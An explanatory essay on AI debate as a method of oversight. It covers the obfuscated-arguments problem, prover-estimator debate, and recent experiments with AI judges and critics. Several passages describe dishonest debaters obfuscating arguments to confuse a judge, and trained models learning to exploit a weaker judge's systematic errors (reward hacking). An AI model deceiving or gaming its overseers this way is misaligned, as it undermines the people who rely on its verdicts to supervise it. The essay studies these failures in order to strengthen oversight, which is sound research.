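A judge can't identify these arguments by their length, because honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already contained about thirty claims. Where a branch had reached a claim simple enough to judge, the two sides hardly disagreed. At most, one gave the claim a nearly 100 percent chance of being true and the other gave it 96 percent. But if thirty claims each have an independent 4 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are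 right is only 29 percent, so two debaters can nearly agree about every claim and still disagree about the answer. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have had to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

### A number that everyone knows is not prime

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge. Nobody has published its factors, for which MathWorld (2005) lists a $200,000 prize. In November 2026 there were rumours that an AI lab could break encryption keys of this size, but no lab had confirmed them, according to The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026). Still, everyone agrees that RSA-2048 is composite, because a fast test can show this without finding a factor.

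Suppose a dishonest debater argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factors other than itself. The argument's two premises are that no such factor is smaller than some number X and that none is larger, and together they imply the conclusion. The honest debater is certain that at least one premise is false but can't say which. Anyone who could tell for every value of X could find the smaller factor by halving the range of possible factors about a thousand times.

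*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* extends the example by dividing the range into many intervals and having the dishonest debater claim that each one contains no factor. RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, so with a thousand intervals, at least 998 of these claims are true.

Here the honest debater has as good a reason to reject the argument without finding its error as Dudley had to reject trisections, since a theorem guarantees that the argument contains one. Convincing the judge is harder, because the honest debater's case rests on a proof that the test for composite numbers works, and the dishonest debater can object to that proof just as the honest debater objected to the premises concerning X. The dishonest debater can say that RSA-2048 has no factors, so the proof must be wrong somewhere, although it is hard to say which step fails.

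Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat a real judge. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in a fairly simple proof is much easier to find than the factors of a 617-digit number. The detection probability is high for the proof and close to zero for the claims about factors, so the lack of a located error supports the proof but not the claims. A commenter asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest argument, and in this case a patient judge probably could. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart because both sides' were long and had the same form. Barnes and Christiano also mention incorrect proofs that people believed for years, as people believed Kempe's.

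### Twenty checks in a thousand steps

In the hard cases, one debater considers a complicated argument safe to trust and the other considers it too likely to contain an error. The steps the judge checks will all be right if the argument is sound, and almost all of them will be right even if it is obfuscated.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and is either sound or wrong in exactly one of them. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 percent chance of finding the flaw, if there is one. If the judge finds nothing and began 50 percent sure that the argument was sound, the formula for fruitless searches says the judge should now be about 50.5 percent sure. A judge who began at 1 percent or 90 percent should also stay at about the same figure. The judge's final confidence therefore depends almost entirely on the prior, as it does for a mathematician who gives a new proof one chance in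 a hundred and looks at it for ten minutes. To get from 50 percent to 90 percent, the judge would have to check 889 of the 1,000 steps without finding a flaw.

Choosing the 20 steps cleverly doesn't solve the problem. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider a conclusion that needs all 1,000 steps and a judge who can learn about a step only by asking about it. They prove that however the judge chooses the 20 questions, there is a flawed argument that the judge will accept at a rate within two percentage points of the rate for the sound one. This holds even if an honest opponent helps the judge and each choice depends on the earlier results.

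A judge who can't check an argument therefore has to choose between soundness, which means that false answers don't win, and completeness, which means that true answers can win. If the judge rejects every argument too long to check, no obfuscated argument can establish a false answer, but a true answer that has only a long argument can't win either. If the judge accepts every such argument that nobody refutes, those true answers can win, but so can false ones. Deciding by coin toss sacrifices some soundness and some completeness.

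The loss of completeness may be large. Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions can't be justified by an argument short or robust enough for a judge to verify by checking steps at random. They also think experts can be rightly 90 percent sure of an answer far more often than they can write an argument for it, in a reasonable time, that a layperson could check.

### Where the comparison with mathematics breaks down

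Mathematicians also give up completeness when they dismiss proofs unread, though for P versus NP this has done little harm so far. A mathematician who rejects a claimed proof that P ≠ NP leaves the question open and can still believe that P ≠ NP, but a judge may have to name a winner. If Alice is right but has only a long argument, and rejecting it makes Bob's answer the official one, the judge endorses a false answer. Rejecting whatever one can't check is sound only if an answer without an acceptable argument counts as unproven rather than false.

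The opposite rule has a similar problem. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) write in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that a debater in classic protocols loses if they fail to find a flaw in the opponent's argument, so a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument to force a draw.

A judge can avoid naming a winner by giving a probability, as judges did in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). They scored log₂ *p*, where *p* was the probability they gave to the correct answer, and lost 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who says 50 percent scores −1 whichever answer is correct. With this scoring and an even prior, checking 20 of 1,000 steps would raise the judge's expected score by only about 0.01, so a round that offered nothing else would not be worth the 0.05 penalty. To break even, the judge would have to check about 100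 steps in that round.

This is a fair way to score the judge, but it still gives the dishonest debater a reason to obfuscate. Each debater's score was log₂ of the probability the judge gave to that debater's answer. If an honest exchange would leave the judge at 10 percent for the false answer, its defender scores about −3.3. If the defender confuses the judge into saying 50 percent, the score rises to −1.

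Trained debaters also adapt to the judge. Most of Fortnow's correspondents don't know how he sorts their manuscripts, and they have made the same few mistakes for decades, so his filters still work. An AI system in training, however, gets feedback from every verdict. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes how models trained on an AI judge's verdicts learn to exploit its systematic errors, especially when the judge is weaker than they are. Training by debate reduced the problem, but the critic may then learn to exploit the judge instead. If a judge accepts "there must be an error somewhere" as a reason to reject long arguments, critics will learn to say it about every long argument. If the judge instead rejects any argument over 500 steps, debaters will learn to keep their arguments just under that limit.

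For the same reason, the judge can't simply look up how often unrefuted arguments have been right. Suppose a judge hears 1,000 debates, in each of which one system defends an answer against a critic. Half of the answers are true, and 100 of the true ones can be defended only with a long argument. Of the 500 systems with a false answer, only 20 have so far tried a long argument. 83 percent of the long arguments (100 of 120) therefore support true answers, so the judge reasonably decides to accept long arguments when the critic finds no flaw.

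But the other systems with false answers will learn that long arguments win. Once all 500 use them, only 100 of 600 long arguments, or 17 percent, support true answers. If the judge then rejects all long arguments, systems gain nothing by defending false answers at length, and the share that support true answers may rise again. This base rate depends on the judge's rule, so a rate measured under one rule is a poor guide to the rate under another. Goldreich's refusal to read proofs of famous problems has much less effect on how many of those proofs are correct.

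Finally, a system that loses a training debate while defending a true answer becomes a little less likely to give such answers in future. Rejecting Heegner's paper did not change it, so Stark could go back to it and find that it had been right. Irving and colleagues suggest saving human time by training a model to predict the judge's verdicts, and such a model could repeat one judge's habitual mistake in thousands of debates that no person reads. Buhl and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, therefore limit their argument for debate to low-stakes settings, where a few mistakes can do only a little damage.

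Even a 2 percent chance of being caught adds up over thousands of debates, so a judge could use a large penalty to deter obfuscated arguments, but it would also fall on honest debaters who make occasional slips. If winning earns 1 point, a penalty of 49 points for a flaw that the judge finds would cancel the average gain from an obfuscated argument, because 0.98 × 1 = 0.02 × 49. If honest debaters get one step in a thousand wrong, 20 random checks will also catch an error in about 2 percent of their long arguments, and the same penalty will cancel their gain. The judge could spare slips that are easy to repair, as mathematicians do, but would then have to work out which errors are fatal.

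### What a judge can borrow from mathematicians

A judge should be able to withhold belief, as a mathematician can. If the prior is near 50 percent and the argument is too long to check, "not shown" is a better verdict than a win for either answer. Debaters should also be able to answer "not shown." Irving and colleagues propose that the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and can show that it is justified. The opponent can challenge this by showing how to settle the question.

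Abstaining has a cost, though. Debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to argue that nobody can know. Designers would notice if this happened all the time, but might not notice that a system had admitted ignorance about a particular question it could have answered. Buhl and colleagues would accept some silence. In their sketch, the protocol returns no answer when the argument is too sensitive to small errors, so its fragility doesn't lead to false outputs. They add that the protocol won't be very useful if this happens for a large share of the relevant questions. (Prover-estimator debate, a protocol from Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, rejects such arguments because it can't tell the true ones from the false.)

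The judge can also ask for the argument in a form that is easier to check, as a mathematician can now ask for a Lean file. This may work for the mathematical parts of a debate. For the rest, the debaters might write out their whole arguments and let a model trained to imitate a human judge look for flaws in every step. Barnes and Christiano point out that this works only if there is enough computing power to check all the steps, and that a complicated debate is then unnecessary.

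A judge could also ask for an argument that can survive a few errors. In an example from Li and colleagues, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so each paper that Bob picks at random has about a one in four chance of exposing an error. Twenty picks would miss every error less than 1 percent of the time. If Alice relied on exactly 50 papers, a single error could overturn her claim, and Bob might have to check them all. A judge could reasonably reject the second argument until Alice found more support.

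A judge can reasonably doubt an argument in proportion to its length when every step has to be right, as in the chain of 1,000 steps. But a long argument that fails only if at least 50 of its 1,000 steps are wrong deserves much less doubt, because 20 random checks would find at least one of those errors about 64 percent of the time. The judge therefore needs to know how many errors it would take to overturn the conclusion.

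A critic who can't locate an error may still be able to show that the other side couldn't know what it claims. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes a test for the factoring example. The critic secretly multiplies two primes, so it knows the product's factors, and asks a fresh copy of the opponent whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. If the copy confidently says no when the answer is yes, the critic has shown that the copy had no basis for its claim.

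A commenter objected to the test because the copy could simply answer "I don't know". The reply was that this answer might count as evidence if the test questions were as hard as the disputed ones, but that nobody yet knew how to state that condition precisely. For some kinds of problem, realistic test questions with known answers are also too hard to make up.

### When the expert is one of the debaters

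A judge has more trouble using warning signs, because the person who can recognize them is usually someone else. Barnes and Christiano note that an honest debater may know that the opponent should be able to find a flaw if there is one, but for a reason the debater can't convey to the judge, such as an intuition from having seen many examples. A reply under their post makes the same point about false arguments. An obfuscated argument may look suspicious to the expert, but that doesn't help "unless they have a way to explain to the judge why it's suspicious". After solving many problems, a physicist may feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean, but be unable to give a layperson any reason to believe it.

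Aaronson could dismiss Blum's proof based on his own experience because he was both the expert and the judge. His colleagues could rely on his opinion because they knew his record and he gained nothing by being wrong. But in a debate, the expert gets a reward if the judge agrees, and an opponent defending a false answer can say that a sound argument seems wrong to them.

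## What have debate protocols and experiments shown about flaws nobody can locate?

A judge could give more weight to "it seems wrong to me" if the debater who said it were penalized for unfounded doubts. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in June 2025 and corrected in July 2026, works roughly this way. One debater, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the parts of an argument but never has to say where the argument fails. The other debater, the prover, earns rewards by predicting whether those probabilities are too high or too low.

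With Alice as the prover and Bob as the estimator, the corrected version has five steps:

1. Alice makes a claim, and Bob says how likely it is to be true.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether the claim would be true in that case. Alice gains if Bob's earlier probability was off in the direction she bet on, and loses if it was off in the other direction.
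5. Alice picks one sub-claim, which becomes the new claim, and the debate returns to step 2. At the last level, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes grow with every round. Alice also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average if Bob thinks she is right.

Suppose a large number is the product of two secret primes, and Alice claims it has no factors. She divides the range that must contain the smaller prime into three parts and claims that each part contains no factor. One of these three claims is false, but neither Alice nor her opponent, Bob, can tell which. Under the older rules, Bob had to dispute one of them, and he would have picked a true one two times out of three.

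Here Bob can give Alice's claim a probability of zero, and then say that exactly one sub-claim is false, with a chance of 1/3 for each. Every random draw contains one false sub-claim, so the claim comes out false, as Bob said, and Alice wins nothing. Each sub-claim now has a probability of 2/3. Alice picks one and bets that 2/3 is too low. If the sub-claim is true she gains 1/3, and if it is false she loses 2/3. She doesn't know where the factor is, so she can expect

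(2/3 × 1/3) − (1/3 × 2/3) = 0.

Betting that 2/3 is too high is no better. Bob can repeat this until a sub-claim concerns a single possible factor, which the judge can test by division.

This works only if Alice knows no more than Bob. If she alone knew the factor, she could pick the part that contains it, bet that 2/3 was too high, and benefit from the flaw in her own argument. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a summary of the first version, raised this possibility. Irving replied that the debaters are supposed to have the same abilities, and that a stronger Alice could make arguments Bob can't defend against. So the protocol deals with flaws that neither debater can locate, but not with flaws that only the prover can locate.

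### Arguments that survive small errors

Bob can also spread doubt this way against an honest Alice. Suppose her claim and all three sub-claims are true, but Bob dishonestly gives the claim a probability of zero, an error of 1. If the claim needs all three sub-claims, he can again say that one of them is false, with a 1/3 chance for each, so his error on each sub-claim is only 1/3. If any two sub-claims are enough to establish the claim, he has to say that at least two are false, so his error on at least one of them must be 2/3 or more. Alice can pick that one and win more.

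Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if the following holds for every ε. Whenever the chance of being wrong about each sub-claim is at most ε, the chance of being wrong about the conclusion is at most ρε, however the errors are arranged. These are the worst cases for three true sub-claims and an ε of 10 percent:

| Sub-claims needed for the conclusion | Chance of being wrong about the conclusion | ρ |
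|---|---|---|
| All three | 30% | 3 |
| Any two | 15% | 1.5 |
| Any one | 10% | 1 |

In the first row, the errors never coincide. In the second, they occur in pairs, and each pair has a 5 percent chance. In the third, all three sub-claims are wrong together.

The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of times the debate splits a claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least

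1/ρᵈ⁺¹

if she knows the answer to every sub-claim and her argument is ρ-stable. Bob can't prevent this, however much computing power he has. Conversely, for every strategy that Alice might use there is a Bob, needing not much more computation than she does, who limits her average payoff to at most

Pr(Alice's answer is right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

Bob can shrink the error term η by computing more, so an Alice who always gives false answers can expect almost nothing.

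Only the first part of the theorem requires stability. If an honest argument is unstable, Alice may lose with it, but she still can't win on average with an obfuscated one. The protocol gives up less completeness than a judge who rejects everything too long to check, because an honest prover can still win with a long argument if it is stable. The guarantee concerns averages over many questions. It gives Alice a reason to learn to answer correctly, but a judge can't use it to determine who is right in a particular debate.

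When sensitivity is high, training requires many debates because the reward for honesty shrinks with every level. With ten levels, developers would need on the order of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, debates to get a useful training signal if any two of three sub-claims are enough, and on the order of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, if all three are needed. The bottom level of the debate also contains 59,049 claims, so debate would offer little advantage over checking them all.

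The proof that a suitable Bob exists doesn't give developers a way to train one, because it constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. The computation he needs also grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. That factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split her claims into only a few parts at a time.

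The first version of the paper defined stability using the conditional probability of each sub-claim given the earlier ones, and the proof of its main theorem did not work. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined as authors for the revision, found the error and fixed it by using the overall probability of each sub-claim instead.

### Which honest arguments fail

If a proof has q steps and every one is necessary, ρ equals q, the worst possible value. If a claim instead needs the support of most published studies and two thirds of them support it, as with Alice's 66 papers out of 99, ρ is about 4 no matter how many studies there are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might require Lean proofs for mathematical sub-claims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

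According to Brown-Cohen and Irving, a claim with enough independent evidence always has a stable argument. They leave open how often people can find such evidence, and whether a judge shown three pieces of it can tell that they are independent. Kempe's readers, for example, might have seemed independent to a judge even if they were not.

Beth Barnes, who had reported the obfuscated arguments in the physics debates, praised the technical work in a comment on the summary of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. But she found the title a bit misleading and didn't think the work should much change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem. In her view, the protocol does not solve her original examples. She had always seen the problem as one of completeness, and she wanted a way to tell honest arguments of a certain kind from dishonest ones that look the same.

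Barnes also pointed out that arguments in which errors can add up, such as proofs that need every step, did not meet the condition under its first, stricter definition. The corrected definition covers them in principle, but covering them removes the protocol's advantage.

She saw two reasons for hope. First, obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, perhaps because they are hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument. The honest debaters in her own trials might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Second, a protocol might be able to test whether the debaters would know which part of an argument contained a flaw if there were one. A mathematician can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, but nobody can tell quickly whether a range of numbers contains a factor of RSA-2048. If a judge could detect that difference,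 debaters who understood their long proofs could win with them again.

### Training a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train players for the first version of the protocol. Both players started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, and debated multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. Larger models judged the simplest claims. Guan and Hou trained the estimator in every iteration to give more accurate probabilities, and the prover in every fifth iteration to earn more reward.

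Guan and Hou report that the players did not learn to argue truthfully and instead settled into degenerate strategies, which either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou conclude that a game can reward honesty at equilibrium even though ordinary training never reaches that equilibrium. They don't think the small scale of the experiment fully explains the failure.

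That conclusion is plausible, since the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right Bob, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Training ran for at most 100 iterations, so the prover had no more than 20 rounds of updates. In tests without training, the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability. The estimator also learned from labels supplied by the larger models, whereas Bob in the theorem plays to minimize Alice's reward. These runs don't show whether a larger model with more training would also fail.

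### Critics that know more than the judge

Other experiments use simpler protocols, in which a critic comments on a finished answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose an answer and then argue for it. The same model also played a critic, which said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The main comparison was with "consultancy", in which the proposer defends the answer without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 test.

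In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a June update, Elasky and colleagues added competition mathematics. The scores below are macro-F1, which weights recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones equally. A perfect judge scores 1.

| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
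| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
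| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as gains for debate over consultancy. The gain for gpt-oss in mathematics is doubtful, though, because its judge did just as well when it saw only the answer, and debate beat consultancy there only because consultancy made the judge worse. In the other four rows, judges also did better with debate than with the answer alone.

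In the May study, which had only the puzzles and the programming problems, debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the three successful pairings, the judges worked through the problem themselves in 78 to 100 percent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, depending on the pairing and the format. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge treated its objection as testimony to summarize. The share of correct verdicts that the judge had checked for itself was lower in debate than in consultancy, falling from 82 to 31 percent for gpt-oss and from 67 to 53 percent for the smallest Qwen judge.

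The judge's own skill at solving the problems did not predict whether debate would help. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5 percent of the puzzles by itself and benefited a great deal, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59 percent of the programming problems and did not. (The puzzles are much harder, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.)

The June update makes even the successful judges look less independent. In one of the successful pairings, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it recognizes) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Part of that drop is probably because the questions critics get wrong are harder. But Elasky and colleagues now think that judges mostly approve whatever the critic concludes. If so, debate passes the critic's knowledge to the judge and helps little when the critic has missed the flaw.

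A single critique gave nearly all the benefit of full debate. In the successful pairings of the May study, the two led to the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time. This suggests that a critic could point to most of the flaws in these answers immediately, for example by giving an input on which a program fails. If so, a protocol that narrows a dispute over many rounds would have added little.

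A commenter on the update objected that this was a "scaffolded grader" rather than debate, because the critic could agree with the proposer and nobody had to win. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their version is not adversarial. They chose it because forcing a model to defend an answer it thinks wrong would have made consultancy look worse than it is. They also had not trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts, so these results don't show how well the judges would perform if they had.

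### Training on a judge's verdicts

Google DeepMind did train its debaters in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). A model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to solve competition mathematics problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged its answers. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In a second, a critic trained alongside the solver argued that the solution was wrong. A third version trained the solver directly on the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy in the first two.

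When the solver trained on the judge's scores alone, its accuracy peaked and then fell while its scores kept rising. With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly but stayed near its peak.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge's scores, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's scores after debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between training on the judge and training on the truth. It improved peak accuracy by only two points, but its stability matters more because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks. A method that holds its accuracy is safer than one whose training has to be stopped at the right moment.

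The researchers also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. Its verdicts then got worse faster, but letting the solver reply to the critic largely made up for this. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from rebuttals, so an extra round may help in training even where it has little effect on individual verdicts.

Several attempts to help the judge failed. Asking the solver to number the steps of its solution made accuracy peak lower and then fall quickly. Preliminary runs that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, which suggests that training debaters with "not shown" as a possible verdict may be difficult. The researchers also had to limit critiques to 150 words, because without a limit the critic soon won almost every debate and accuracy collapsed. The limit kept training stable, but it may also have kept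 the critic from explaining subtle errors.

In another test, the researchers trained the critic using the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. A critic can evidently detect that a solution is wrong and still fail to convince the judge, as Barnes and Christiano had seen with people.

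The DeepMind paper compares its results with those of another reinforcement-learning experiment from about the same time. Training by debate made the solver more accurate in both experiments, but in the other one the judge's verdicts got worse. The outcomes may have differed because the starting model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems.

Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate, imitated training more cheaply by "best-of-n" selection, which means generating many answers and keeping the one the judge rates highest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers to each question, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 replies to each critique, which cost about $500 a question. Over 28 questions, adding a critic generally made the selected answers more accurate, but selecting the strongest critiques added almost nothing. Replies from the proposer helped with programming and visual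 puzzles but hurt with Lean proofs.

One of the programming questions shows how little can separate a critic who finds a flaw from one who doesn't. In the question, N arms with M points each meet at a centre, and a walker moves at random between neighbouring points. The program had to compute the average number of steps the walker takes, starting from the centre, to visit every point. It used the formula NM(NM + N − 1), which gives 6 for two arms of one point each. One critique calculated 6 as well and concluded that the formula was right in this case. Another calculated 4 and announced a counterexample, and the judge's confidence in the program fell to zero. Both critiques were wrong about the answer, which is 5, because the first step reaches one end and getting from there to the other takes four steps on average. But the second had still found a case on which the program fails.

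On another programming question, even the strongest critiques contained no working counterexample, and selecting for stronger critiques made the chosen answers less accurate. This is the closest these experiments came to testing a flaw that neither side could locate, but the result comes from a single question.

### What an answer key can test

Nearly all these experiments used problems with known answers, so that the researchers could tell when the judge was right. A problem can have a known answer even if no debater can locate the flaw in a wrong one, for example when its setter made it by multiplying two secret primes. But the experiments mostly used programs, puzzles and competition mathematics, where a capable critic can often find a failing input, an inconsistent square or a bad calculation.

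Guan and Hou tested a protocol designed for flaws that nobody can locate, but they tested it on reading questions that they expected any competent reader to answer easily. Elasky and colleagues say the obfuscated arguments problem does not directly apply to their protocol. The DeepMind researchers say the most critical open question is whether debate also helps when nobody can verify the answer.

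Irving said in 2025 that experiments since the physics trials had lacked the statistical power to detect obfuscated arguments, and that he wanted datasets built to look for them. Barnes asked for well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate. She also wanted researchers to ask whether a protocol reaches the right answer very reliably, instead of whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

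Her stricter standard matters because rare flaws hardly affect an average. Suppose that 95 percent of wrong answers contain a flaw that a critic can find, and 5 percent contain one that nobody can locate. A protocol that catches 90 percent of the first kind and none of the second still catches 85.5 percent of all wrong answers, which could easily beat its baseline.
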